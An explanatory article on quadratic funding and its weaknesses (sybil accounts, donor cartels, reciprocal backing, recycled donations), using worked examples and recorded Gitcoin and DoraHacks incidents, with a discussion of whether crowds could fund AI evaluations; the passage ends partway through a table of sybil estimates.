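# Sybil attacks and collusion in plural funding, and the risk to crowd-funded AI evaluations

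## What is plural funding, and what are sybil attacks and collusion?

Plural funding is a family of mechanisms that divide a shared pool of money according to many people's contributions or votes, giving extra weight to broad support. A sponsor, such as a foundation or a company, provides the pool. Members of the public give small sums to the projects they like, and a formula divides the sponsor's money according to the pattern of their gifts. Some versions use votes instead of gifts. Each participant gets a budget of credits and spends one credit for one vote on a project, four for two votes, and nine for three.

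The best-known plural funding mechanism is quadratic funding (QF), which uses donations to decide how a sponsor's money is divided among projects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out its formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). Under QF, a project with many separate donors gets far more of the sponsor's money than a project with few, which gives people a reason to invent donors or organise real ones.

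### Public goods and the quadratic formula

A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose 100 people use a free computer program, and each extra dollar of maintenance is worth 5 cents to each of them. A donated dollar produces $5 of benefit, but the donor gets only 5 cents of it. Each user does best by waiting for somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding, so the program is underfunded. Buterin and colleagues show that the shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit. Funding the good from taxes by majority vote usually raises more, but the result follows the median voter, so a good that matters a great deal to a small group may get nothing.

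Under QF, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. For donations c₁, c₂, … cₙ the funding is:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose two projects each raise $100. The first has 100 donors who give $1 each. The square roots of their donations add up to 100, and 100 squared is 10,000, so the project is due $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. The second has a single donor who gives $100. The square root of that donation is 10, and 10 squared is 100, so the sponsor adds nothing.

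Multiplying out the square shows that the sponsor's $9,900 comes from pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of its two gifts. The 100 small donors form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2. A lone donor forms no pair, so the sponsor adds nothing to that donor's gift.

The formula squares the sum to cancel free riding. When 100 people have each given $1, a small increase in any one gift brings the project 100 times as much. If a user of the program above gains 5 cents from each dollar of funding, giving an extra dime would bring in about $10 and return about 50 cents of benefit to that user, so giving more is worthwhile. As the program gets more money, further maintenance becomes less valuable, and the donors stop when another dollar of funding is worth one cent to each of them. That dollar is then worth exactly $1 to all 100 together, so a planner who counted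 everybody's benefit would stop at the same point. In the general proof, each donor likewise gives until their own benefit from one more dollar of funding equals their share of the sum of square roots. Those shares add up to one, so the donors' combined benefit from that dollar is $1.

This result depends on Buterin and colleagues' assumptions that the organisers can identify every citizen and tell them apart, and that each citizen considers only their own benefit when giving. They also initially assume that taxes will cover whatever funding the formula requires.

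### How a real round works

The main operator of QF has been Gitcoin, a grants platform that grew up around Ethereum and mostly funds open-source software. Foundations, non-profits and companies give Gitcoin money that must go to public goods, and Gitcoin distributes it in rounds. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the procedure. Staff or volunteer "round managers" vet the projects by hand and admit a fixed list. The sponsor's money forms a matching pool of fixed size, usually $50,000 to $200,000. For a set period, anyone can donate any amount to any project on the list. When the round closes, the organisers calculate each project's raw subsidy, which is the QF amount minus the donations themselves. The raw subsidies almost never add up to exactly the size of the pool, so the organisers scale them all by the same factor to match it. Most rounds also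 set a matching cap, which limits the share of the pool that any one project can take, and pass the excess to projects below the cap.

An invented round with a pool of $5,400 and a cap of 60% shows the steps. Each of its three projects raises $100.

| Project | Donors | QF amount | Raw subsidy | Match after scaling | Match after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 giving $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,950 | $3,240 |
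| B | 10 giving $10 | $1,000 | $900 | $450 | $2,160 |
| C | 1 giving $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The scaling factor here is one half. For a sponsor with limited funds, Buterin and colleagues proposed paying each project a fraction α of its QF amount plus a fraction 1 − α of its plain donations. Scaling the raw subsidies by α gives the same payments. On their analysis, every widely supported project then falls short by about the same factor, 1/α, which is close to the best that a fixed budget allows. But Gitcoin's organisers learn the factor only when the round is over, so donors cannot know beforehand how much match a dollar will bring in. The cap, a blunt limit on concentration, departs from the theory altogether. In the invented round, it multiplies B's match by almost five, although nobody gave B more money.

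A fixed pool also makes the projects compete with each other. In the original model, a project could gain a thousand donors without affecting the others' funding. In a Gitcoin round, any matching money that one project wins reduces what is left for the rest.

Real caps can bind hard. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports on a round for software developers' tools that had a $200,000 pool and a cap of 5%, or $10,000 a project. Ten projects hit the cap and between them took half the pool. One of the ten had about 600 donors and another had 29, to judge by the published match per donor, and both received the same $10,000. (The organisers used a variant of the formula, connection-oriented quadratic funding or CO-QF, which gives more weight to agreement between donors from different groups.)

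Gitcoin's rounds have labels that recur throughout the literature: "GR" for the older rounds and "GG" for the newer ones, numbered in a single sequence. Gitcoin dates the first, GR1, to 2019, when about 200 contributors took part and the round raised $38,000. By the end of GR15, the programme had distributed $50.82 million. The platform then moved to new software. According to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model compiled from Gitcoin's forum, two rounds called Alpha and Beta followed in early 2023, and the numbering resumed that August with GG18. By Gitcoin's count, GG18 took in $680,000 from 328,000 contributions, an average of about two dollars each.

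QF has since become a smaller part of what Gitcoin does. GG24, which opened in October 2025, gave out about $1.8 million through what Gitcoin describes as six funding mechanisms. Luz, in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, reports that the QF part, run for Gitcoin by the donation platform Giveth, gave $300,000 to 64 projects and had 1,286 donors. Early in 2026, Mathilda DV.eth (2026), in *[PROPOSAL] Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, put forward a draft plan to retire the Gitcoin Grants name and replace the big rounds with smaller, single-theme campaigns with curated entry and payment by milestone. In a June post on the same forum, Gitcoin (2026) put the total distributed at over $60 million and suggested using QF and the platform's other tools to address problems that AI is creating, such as lost jobs, weakened judgement and concentrated power. The post did not propose paying for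 tests of AI models.

### Why a crowd might choose AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a stranger write malicious software or how often it gives a dangerous answer about drug doses. Red-teaming is the kind of evaluation that searches for failures by attacking the model, for instance with requests worded to slip past its safeguards. Once somebody publishes the results, a hospital, a regulator and a rival developer can all use them without using them up, so each has a reason to let another pay for the work. (This doesn't apply to results that stay private, and some tests lose their value if the questions get out.) A sponsor willing to pay may not know which tests are most needed. Buterin and colleagues start from the same problem, in which a funder wishes to support public goods but "is ill-informed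 about the appropriate goods to create". Nurses, teachers or speakers of a minority language may know of failures that no grant officer has thought to look for, and under QF a small group with a strong need can signal it by giving more. The sponsor would still vet the list of projects, as the paper expects any philanthropist to do. It is doubtful whether donors can judge what they are paying for. A round manager told Miller and colleagues that donors lack the time to read every project description and fall back on the names they remember. The quality of a safety test is also much harder to judge from outside than that of software, whose users at least find out whether it works.

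### Sybil attacks, collusion and campaigning

In a sybil attack, one person or group poses as many independent donors or voters. Buterin and colleagues call this fraud, in which a single citizen "misrepresents herself as many". In the invented round above, project C's only donor could open 100 accounts and give $1 from each. The total gift would still be $100, but C's raw subsidy would rise from nothing to $9,900, the same as A's. On a platform where donors pay from cryptocurrency wallets, the accounts cost almost nothing, since anyone can create as many wallets as they like.

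Collusion involves real people. Donors, voters or recipients coordinate to gain at the expense of the other participants. The 2018 paper divides it by who is coordinating with whom:

- *Horizontal collusion* takes place among participants with similar goals. Ten project leaders might agree that each will donate to all ten projects, although none of them would have supported the other nine unprompted.
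- *Vertical collusion* joins participants to someone in a different position, either a project that stands to receive the money or an outsider with an interest in the result, who offers them payment on condition that they donate as told. The reward is a quid pro quo. It might be cash, a refund of the donation with something on top, or a favour.

The distinction between a sybil attack and collusion matters for defence. A perfect identity check would stop the donor with 100 accounts, but not 100 real people who were each paid $5 to give $1, because they would all pass the check. Some schemes have features of both. For example, a buyer who pays real people for the use of their verified accounts, and then makes all the donations alone, is both bribing them and posing as them.

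Honest campaigning differs from sybil attacks and collusion, at least in the clear cases. A project tells people what it does and asks for their support. The donors are real, nobody pays them, and each makes up their own mind. A campaign works by changing what people think of the project, which a bribe doesn't need to do.

The boundary between campaigning and horizontal collusion is much less clear, and people who run rounds disagree about where it lies. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight round managers, all volunteers from outside Gitcoin's staff. Six complained that QF gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said that a project with many friends in the cryptocurrency world could "slightly farm the mechanism" by having its supporters donate round after round. Those supporters are real and may well be sincere. Another of the six thought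 the problem corrected itself, since a project that makes a lot of noise and delivers nothing loses its backers after a round or two. Some managers valued the campaigning itself because it brought people together, and one counted that, rather than the best division of the money, among the main purposes of a round. Eight people are too few to show how common each view is.

The theory does not settle the matter either. Miller and colleagues prove that if even one donor gives partly out of concern for another person who benefits from the project, QF gives the project more than the optimal amount. By that standard, a loyal fan base, a circle of friends and a set of fake accounts all cause the same kind of error. Miller and colleagues also note that a fake account could be modeled as a donor with strong sympathy for its creator. The 2018 paper describes "a bit of a paradox" in that QF is supposed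 to build communities, but its results are only reliable where strong community ties are absent. Defining collusion by the harm it does to other participants does not help much either, because with a fixed pool a successful honest campaign also takes money from other projects.

The remaining questions are whether the donors are separate people, whether anyone paid them, and whether they would have given without an agreement to act together. A formula cannot determine any of this from a list of accounts and amounts alone. After the developers' round in GG24, a co-founder of the project Recon wrote on Gitcoin's forum that the team had spent a lot of time promoting its fundraiser. Recon had come fifth by amount donated and thirteenth by number of donors, but only 28th by matching funds received. Nobody in the exchange suggested that Recon had cheated, but an organiser replied that only nine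 of its donations, worth about $150, had met the conditions for matching, and that four of the nine came from people who had given to no other project, a pattern that the variant formula discounts heavily.

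## Why does it pay to fake or coordinate donors?

In QF, the match grows with the number of donors as well as the sum they give, so anyone who can make one donor look like several gets a larger match for the same money. Under an ordinary one-to-one match, splitting a gift between accounts would not change the amount matched.

### The profit from fake donors

Buterin and colleagues work through the fraud for a sponsor with a limited budget. They set the matching weight α, the fraction of the QF amount that the sponsor can afford, at 0.1. One person poses as 20 donors and gives x dollars from each account, or 20x in total. The square roots add up to 20√x, which squares to 400x, and a tenth of that is 40x. If the project's money goes to her own bank account, she doubles her money. With n accounts she pays nx and receives αn²x, so she breaks even at n = 1/α, or ten accounts here. Beyond that,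 the profit rises fast, and with 100 accounts she pays 100x and receives 1,000x.

Actual rounds are easier to cheat than the 1/α threshold suggests. The calculation leaves out a term from the paper's funding rule, under which a project also receives a fraction 1 − α of the donations made to it. With that term, the 20 accounts return 58x instead of 40x, and even two accounts make a profit. Gitcoin's rounds follow the full rule, so whatever the scaling factor, a person who donates to her own project gets all her money back and the whole match is profit.

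The cost of the accounts holds her back. Suppose each one costs $5 to buy or set up and gives $1, and α stays at 0.1. Thirty accounts cost $150 and earn a match of $87, so she loses money. She breaks even at 51 accounts, and 100 accounts leave her $490 ahead. If she gives $10 from each account instead of $1, she breaks even at six. The larger donations cost her nothing because they come back to her, so a fixed price per account does little to deter anyone who can tie up cash for a few weeks.

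Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, call a mechanism sybil-proof if no participant can earn more with several identities, after paying for them, than with one. In their example, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities each presents, each identity costs 0.1, and the other participants have three identities in total. After paying for identities, a participant expects to earn 2.4 with one, 3.8 with two, and a maximum of about 6.8 with 14. One of their remedies is to shrink the total reward as more identities appear. In QF with an unlimited budget, every new donor instead increases the total. A fixed pool keeps the total constant, as in their example.

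### Who loses when the pool is fixed

In a round with a fixed pool, the other projects bear the cost of the fraud. The sponsor would bear it if it paid whatever the formula required. In the invented round from the previous section, the pool was $5,400 and each project raised $100: A from 100 donors, B from ten and C from one. If only C's backers change their behaviour and there is no matching cap, the pool divides as follows.

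| What C's backers do | A's match | B's match | C's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor gives $100 | $4,950 | $450 | $0 |
| The same donor gives $1 from each of 100 accounts | $2,583 | $235 | $2,583 |
| The same donor gives 10 cents from each of 1,000 accounts | $483 | $44 | $4,873 |
| Two real donors give $100,000 each | $254 | $23 | $5,123 |

With 100 fake accounts, C gains about $2,583, of which $2,367 would otherwise have gone to A and $215 to B. The sponsor spends $5,400 in every case, so it can't detect the fake accounts from its total spending. A and B may not notice either, because they would also get smaller matches than they hoped for if the round were popular.

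The fixed pool weakens the incentive to keep adding accounts. Going from 100 accounts to 1,000 less than doubles C's match, because C already has nearly half the pool and can't get more than all of it. If accounts cost $5 each, the most profitable number here is about 235, which cost $1,175 and bring in roughly $3,700. A thousand accounts would cost more than they brought in.

The last row of the table involves no fake accounts. QF restrains a single large donor because the match grows only with the square root of that donor's gift. Miller and colleagues show that a group can escape this restraint, because when all its members raise their gifts together, the raw subsidy grows in proportion to what they give. Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* describes how two people can do this by each putting a large sum M into a fake project that splits its funds between them. Their raw subsidy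 is 2M, which grows without limit as M grows, so they can take nearly all of a fixed pool. In the table, the two donors get their $200,000 back along with the match. A cap of 60% would hold C to $3,240, but A would still fall to $1,980 and B to $180, and a pair with several projects on the list could collect up to the cap on more than one of them.

### Estimates of what an attack would cost

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of what a sybil attack would cost, though for voting in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) rather than for QF. Members of a DAO hold tokens and use them to vote on matters such as how to spend its treasury or change its software. The usual rule is linear, with one vote per token, which gives large holders most of the power. Some designers have proposed a quadratic rule instead, under which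 a wallet with w tokens casts √w votes. A holder with 10,000 tokens in one wallet then has 100 votes. But if the holder splits the tokens equally among 100 wallets, each wallet casts ten votes, for a total of 1,000.

Supporters of the quadratic rule have argued that transaction fees would make such splitting too expensive. Bennett and colleagues tested this with a model in which the attacker pays to fund each wallet and again to vote with it, with allowance for a one-off set-up cost and a minimum balance. They prove that the attacker does best to split the tokens evenly. Under the quadratic rule, each wallet should hold tokens worth as much as its fees, so half the budget goes on tokens and half on fees. Apart from the set-up cost, the number of votes is the budget divided by 2√c, where c is the total fees per wallet. Twice the money therefore buys twice the votes, just as under the linear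 rule. If the fees doubled, the attacker would need only about 41% more money to cast the same number of votes.

Bennett and colleagues then took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five large DAOs. ENS runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, Compound is a lending service and Uniswap is a token exchange. Arbitrum and ZKsync are networks built on top of Ethereum. For each proposal, the researchers added up the voting power of everybody who had taken part and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to equal it, using the token's price and the network's fees at the time. The averages were:

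| DAO | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Linear cost as a multiple of quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

Almost all of the reduction depends on splitting the money across wallets. On Uniswap, an attacker who kept the same $74,900 in one wallet would have only 1/259 of the votes needed. Given that ratio, the paper's formula implies an attack with roughly 130,000 wallets, each with about 28 cents' worth of tokens and another 28 cents in fees. An attack that large would be hard to miss, but people who noticed it might still be unable to stop the vote.

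The quadratic figures are hypothetical, because these DAOs count votes by token. If they switched to quadratic voting, honest holders could split their tokens too, and the attacker would have to beat a higher total. Bennett and colleagues also point out that a visible attack might bring out more voters. However, an attacker would not need to match every vote cast if honest voters disagreed. The two columns also measure different kinds of expense. The attacker could later resell the tokens counted in the linear figures, but would lose half of each quadratic figure to fees.

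These dollar amounts are not estimates of what it costs to capture a QF round. A DAO attacker has to win a vote, whereas a QF attacker profits from any extra match and can keep the attack small. Splitting the same sum across n wallets also gains more under QF, because it multiplies votes by √n but the QF amount by n, since the formula squares the total. But the DAO model assumes that anyone can vote from any number of wallets unchecked, while QF platforms usually screen donors' accounts. In both settings, a flat fee per account makes an attack cost money but doesn't rule it out.

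### Why a cartel of real donors is fragile

Real people can pass an identity check, but someone who recruits them runs the risk that they will cheat each other, which the owner of 100 fake accounts does not. Buterin and colleagues illustrate this with a cartel of 100 people who each put $1,000 into a project and share its funding equally. With α at 0.1, the project receives $1,000,000. Each member gets $10,000 back, a gain of $9,000.

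If one member secretly gives nothing, the funding falls to $980,100 and each member's share falls to $9,801. But the defector keeps her $1,000, so she ends up $801 better off than if she had paid, while the other 99 are each $199 worse off. Every member has the same incentive to defect, and the shares shrink as more of them do. Once only 31 members are still paying, each share is worth $961, so those who paid $1,000 lose money.

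This is the same free riding that QF is supposed to prevent. In the full cartel, a member's last dollar raises the project's funding by $10, but the member gets only a hundredth of that, or 10 cents. The return is so low because the sponsor's budget is limited. With α at 1, the last dollar would add $100 and the member would get back exactly $1, so nobody would gain by holding back. Buterin and colleagues therefore recommend a modest α as one deterrent to tight groups, along with audits of small groups that receive a lot of money.

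Sharing the revenue fails to hold the cartel together because members get their share whether or not they paid in. An organiser can fix that by paying only people who prove they donated. Suppose the project's owner promises $1,100 to each person who can show a donation of $1,000. A recruit gains $100 by donating and nothing otherwise. With 100 recruits, the owner pays out $110,000, receives $1,000,000 and keeps $890,000. The recruits don't need to trust each other, or even know of each other. On a public blockchain, anyone can look up a payment, so the proof costs nothing.

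An employer is better placed to coordinate donors than a cartel of strangers is. It knows its staff by name, can ask for receipts and reimburse them, and will deal with the same people for years. It may not need to offer anything explicitly if employees believe that managers will notice who gave. An AI lab would have all these advantages in getting its staff to donate to an evaluation it favoured.

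### Project owners who fund each other

Project owners in a round can also collude without paying anyone, by donating to each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) calls this reciprocal backing, whether the exchange is tacit or explicit. Suppose two owners have $100 each, in a round with no limit on matching money. If each gives the full $100 to their own project, neither gets a match or gains anything. If each splits the $100 equally between the two projects, both projects have a QF amount of $200, and each owner is $100 better off. But an owner who accepts the other's $50 and puts all $100 into their own project gains $191, while the partner loses $50.

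In a single round, then, each owner does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who both follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But Gitcoin's rounds repeat. In 2020 they came every two or three months, and the same projects could enter each time. An owner who cheats gains an extra $91 once and gives up $100 in every later round, if the partner refuses to deal again. On these payoffs, keeping the bargain is worthwhile if the chance of another round with the same partner is better than about 48%. Pasquini proves that an indefinite series of rounds can sustain reciprocal backing in this way. (Splitting works for voters too. Under quadratic voting, two people who each back the other's favourite as well as their own both multiply their power by √2, as *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive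 Funding* (2025) shows for voters whom the organisers have selected.)

Larger rings can work even when many members cheat. Suppose 25 owners agree to spread their money evenly over all 25 projects. With unlimited matching money, an owner who keeps the agreement still makes a profit if only 20% of the ring keeps it. If everyone keeps it, each dollar earns a profit of $24.

A limited pool makes this much less attractive. When the raw subsidies come to 20 times the pool, about 60% of the ring must reciprocate for an owner to profit, and full cooperation earns $1.20 on the dollar instead of $24. Pasquini found that in Gitcoin's seventh round, in the autumn of 2020, the raw subsidies were close to 20 times the pool in two of the three main categories and 12 times in the third. In the eighth round, that December, they were close to 50 times the pool in two categories and 120 times in the other.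 At 120 times, the same ring would earn 20 cents on the dollar with full cooperation, which is still a high return on money committed for two or three weeks.

Pasquini also measured how often project teams backed each other in those two rounds, using the lists of team members that projects had registered with Gitcoin. The recipients' teams reciprocated about 20% of the donations that team members made to other projects. He regards this as a lower bound, because the lists may have been incomplete. The reciprocated donations were not necessarily part of a bargain, since developers in a small field use each other's software and may want to support it.

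Pasquini predicted that reciprocal donations would tend to go to other categories. Each category had its own pool, so owners in different categories were not competing for the same money and had more to gain from backing each other. This prediction could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the data gave it little support. In the category for community projects, 71% of reciprocal donations went to other categories, which contained 67% of the projects. Among applications, only 56% went to other categories, which also contained 67% of the projects.

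### When donors care about one another

Donors who want each other to benefit don't need an owner to enforce a bargain, since a friend who gives because the project matters to you isn't tempted to defect. But friendship distorts the result in the same direction as a cartel does, and the model behind Miller and colleagues' overfunding theorem explains why.

The model gives each donor a "sympathy coefficient" towards every other person, which is zero if the donor does not care about that person's benefit and one if the donor values it as much as their own. The original proof that QF is optimal assumes that all these coefficients are zero, so donors stop giving when their own benefits from the last dollar add up to $1. With sympathy, they stop when their own benefits *plus* the benefits they feel on behalf of others add up to $1. This total counts some people's benefit more than once, so the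 last dollar produces less than a dollar of real benefit and the project is overfunded.

Even mild sympathy can have a large effect. Suppose that 100 people use a program and each cares a tenth as much about every other user's benefit as about their own. Each donor then acts as if the program were worth 10.9 times what it is worth to them. By the time they stop giving, the last dollar of funding produces only about nine cents of benefit across all 100 users.

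In a fixed pool, the excess comes out of other projects. Miller and colleagues give an example in which one project benefits two people and another benefits only one. That one person has many friends who get nothing from the project but care about her as much as about themselves. As the number of friends grows, her project's share of the pool approaches 100% without anyone lying, taking money or making an agreement, even though the other project would help twice as many people.

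The theorem depends on how one measures welfare. Miller and colleagues count only what people gain personally and leave out the satisfaction of seeing a friend benefit, to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Their model also assumes that everyone who benefits can donate. In practice, many never will, because they are children, have no money to spare, or have not heard of the round. A donor who gives out of concern for these people may make up for their missing donations and bring the funding closer to the right amount.

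The theorem gives organisers no natural line between collusion and friendship. Even slight sympathy between donors produces excess funding, and the excess grows with the sympathy. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, write that mathematically "there is no difference" between good natural coordination and bad planned coordination. Organisers can forbid bribes and false identities, but ordinary social ties would still distort the funding. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen argue instead for changing the formula so that a project receives more when its supporters come from different social groups than when they all belong to one.

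## What attacks have funding rounds recorded?

Gitcoin has published most of what is publicly known about attacks on QF. After each of its older rounds, it posted a "governance brief" for its stewards, the community members who voted on whether to pay out the results. As the theory predicts, the briefs describe owners with fake accounts, bribes and money that returns to its source. They also describe people the models leave out, who donate in the hope of getting free tokens and do not care who gets the match. The briefs are much less reliable on how much money this diverted, because reviewers could rarely find out who was behind an account.

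### Fake donors and duplicate projects

Gitcoin (2022) listed the attacks on GR9, which closed in March 2021 after about 12,000 people had donated. Some were crude. One person opened several accounts without trying to hide that they were linked, and staff deactivated them all. Another submitted several projects under the same name, and reviewers rejected them.

Listing a project twice does not increase its total funding under the plain QF formula. If 100 donors each split $1 equally between two copies of a project, each copy has a QF amount of $5,000, and together they get the same $10,000 as a single project would. Duplicates can gain money when a cap limits each project, or when the copies draw on different pools. In GR9, the DROPS Foundation had one project in the applications category and another in the community category, with similar donors. Gitcoin already had a rule that reduced the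 match from people who backed the same projects, but it worked only within a category. After some argument with the founders, Gitcoin turned off matching for one of the two projects.

Impersonation doesn't require fake donors. During GR7, before Gitcoin reviewed new entries, an impostor listed a project in the name of Lukso, a blockchain company. The page collected money from real people until a community member reported it.

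Fake donors are often easier to find than the person who controls them. Gitcoin's *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* describes the dispute that followed when a reviewer suspended Fileverse, a file-sharing application, during GR15 in September 2022. A group of sybil accounts had donated only to Fileverse, and analysts attributed nearly 70% of its earlier donations to sybils. The project stood to receive more than $47,000 in matching money on about $2,500 of donations. The investigators suspected that early fake donations were meant to move the project up the site's listings and raise the match offered to new donors. This would attract real donors, whose donations would still count even if Gitcoin caught every fake account.

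The founders denied any part in it. They pointed out that some of the percentages used against them were based on only 31 donors, and that a founder's donation, which Gitcoin had called simultaneous with a sybil's, was made 32 minutes earlier. They argued that a rival who wanted Fileverse expelled could have produced the same pattern. Gitcoin's fraud lead replied that a saboteur would have been repeating a tactic that had failed to get the project suspended in two earlier rounds. The founders then examined 198 addresses that had used the same transfer service as the attackers. They found that 87 of them followed a common script and donated to one project each, and that some of the 87 had donated to a project other than Fileverse.

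Gitcoin concluded that somebody had deliberately targeted Fileverse, but it could not link the attack to the project's owners. It kept Fileverse in the round and excluded the sybil donations. Expelling projects that receive fake donations would give rivals an easy way to get competitors removed. But if organisers only delete the donations, a dishonest owner risks very little by faking them.

### Donating for free tokens

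In February 2021, Maskbook, a project that had raised money through Gitcoin, issued a token and gave some to everyone who had donated in earlier rounds. This was an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens, often to a project's early users or supporters. Gitcoin did not class it as an attack, and Maskbook gave up its matching money when people objected. But the donors had received something valuable for small gifts, and other people could donate in the hope of a similar reward.

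Projects had also used Gitcoin's public donor data to decide who should get tokens. During GR9, what looked like scripts made small donations from many addresses, apparently to get as many of them as possible into that data, a practice called airdrop farming. Gitcoin first responded by removing those donations from the data feed.

Farmers shift matching money whether or not they intend to. In the GR9 brief, Gitcoin suggested that bots would skew the results if they picked projects likely to issue tokens, but not if they gave evenly to all. Under the plain formula, equal donations to every project also move money. Suppose 100 bots each give $1 to each of the three projects in the invented round from the first section, with its $5,400 pool and no cap. Project A's match falls from $4,950 to about $3,120, B's rises from $450 to about $1,340, and C, which had one donor and no match, gets about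 $930. The bots add the same number of donors to every project, which most helps the project with the fewest donors.

GR13, in March 2022, produced some evidence of how farmers recruit each other. Gitcoin's *GR13 Governance Brief* describes a jump in the sybils that reviewers found in one batch of accounts. The fraud team hypothesized, but had not yet tested, that the jump was linked to a Chinese-language video urging viewers to open extra accounts and donate for airdrops. The video's caption mentioned tens of thousands of yuan due from one airdrop and several hundred thousand already collected from others. Traffic from China rose at about the same time.

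By GR14, in mid-2022, some owners had apparently found a way to use the farmers. One attack listed in Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* was paying influencers to announce that a project would probably reward its donors. The owner promises the donors nothing and never deals with them, and the farmers use their own accounts and money. Gitcoin did not name those involved or say how many such payments it had found.

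Motives are hard to separate. Gitcoin's fraud lead wrote that a single sybil ring might both farm airdrops and direct matching money to a chosen project, partly to hide the second aim behind the first. Gitcoin counted anyone who gave to the same project from several accounts as a sybil, whatever their motive. Someone who donated from only one account in the hope of receiving tokens was not a sybil under this rule.

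### Rewards for donors

During GR9, several projects promised tokens to anyone who donated to them. Gitcoin said it would remove a project from matching if it had clear proof of such an exchange. Other cases were less explicit. A project called Minerva, for example, mentioned that it would soon have a token but didn't promise any to donors.

Some projects have offered donors rewards other than money. During GR14, the social media application Lenster gave out digital badges known as POAPs, and community members reported a noticeable rise in its donations. Another project offered donors a special role on its chat server. When Gitcoin published its brief, it had not yet analysed the effect of the badges, and it said it still needed a policy clearly defining quid pro quo. It had previously allowed one project to give a non-transferable token to a fixed group of existing followers, reasoning that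 this encouraged people who already supported the project and did not use a reward to attract new ones.

An organiser at DoraHacks, a company that runs programming contests and funding rounds, also reported that projects which promised airdrops did better than others. In *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* (2021), the organiser described seeing this at a contest in Beijing, in an online round with 92 registered projects, and on Gitcoin. The post gives no figures, and projects with a token to offer may have had larger followings anyway. Because projects had competed so hard in the final days of the online round, DoraHacks announced a stricter "grace period" for later rounds, in which it would verify projects' identities and search the voting records for sybil attacks.

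In an undated notice, *BUIDL Community Guidelines for Grant and Hackathon Participation*, DoraHacks confirmed cases of fraud, sybil attacks and vote bribery that users had reported over the previous two weeks. Penalties ranged from the loss of illegitimate votes to disqualification. DoraHacks did not publish the number of cases or the sums involved. Token rewards have also attracted fake activity outside donation rounds, including a sybil attack on the software registry npm.

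### Recycled donations

An owner who donates to her own project can donate the same money again if she gets it back before the round closes. Two organisers tried this in Taipei in December 2023 and described it in *We became Sybils and attacked a quadratic funding event* (Mashbean, 2023). The six-day round had a $3,000 pool, 13 projects and no identity checks, and the software sent each donation straight to the project. One organiser donated $300, the other immediately sent $300 back to a new address, and they repeated the process. With 12 addresses, they generated about $4,900 of apparent donations in the last six hours.

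They estimated that ten donors had given about $200 in genuine gifts across all the projects. Under the plain formula, 12 donations of $300 earn a raw subsidy of $39,600. The ten real donors could have earned at most $1,800 for the projects they backed, even if each had given $20 to the same one. That fits Mashbean's estimate that the attack would take over 90% of the pool. The pair said they wanted the money to pay for a better-run round. When Mashbean wrote, it was unclear whether the sponsor would pay out at all. The month before, Mashbean's group had deliberately left its own $1,400 round open to sybils, and nobody had attacked it.

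The Taipei attack needed new addresses, but a project's owner can profit with just one extra address if the project already has some real donors. Suppose ten people give $1 each, for a raw subsidy of $90. If the owner then gives $100 from her own wallet, the subsidy rises to $290, and she gets her $100 back through the project. Gitcoin excluded donations from recipients' own wallets when it calculated the results of its Beta Round, which ran in April and May 2023 with pools totalling $1.25 million. It also excluded suspected bots and addresses that had passed its identity check but belonged to known sybil networks, and it revised the published results twice as it found errors and more sybils.

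A participant in that round complained that the results still encouraged people to cycle money through the platform. One project received a match of $7,130 on $2,340 from nine donors, while another received $5,909 on only $500 from 41 donors. The participant did not accuse either project of cheating. QF can produce a result like the first project's when a few donors each give a lot, and recycled money would look the same. In its first Citizens Round, which was small, Gitcoin also found evidence that many of the donors to some projects were bots, and it suspected airdrop farming.

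### How many of the accounts were fake?

From GR11 to GR14, Gitcoin estimated the share of its donors who were sybils, which it called the sybil incidence. Reviewers judged a sample of accounts, and statisticians used their verdicts to make the estimate. Gitcoin used a separate process to decide which accounts to flag. It followed a reviewer's verdict if there was a confident one, then a fixed rule if one applied, and otherwise a machine-learning model. The second-to-last column of the table compares the number of accounts flagged with the number of sybils estimated from the reviewers' verdicts.

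| Round | Estimated sybil incidence (95% interval) | Accounts flagged (share of donors) | Share of contributions flagged | Flags as a share of estimated sybils | Published "fraud tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR11, September 2021 | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | 853 (5.3%) | 6.6% | 83% | $5,787 |
| GR12, December 2021 | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 8,100 (27.9%) | 21.7% | 170% | none given |
| GR13, March 2022 | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 2,071 (11.9%) | none given | 84% | none given |
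| GR14, mid-2022 | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 16,073 (35.8%) | 26.9% | 162% | $879,000 |

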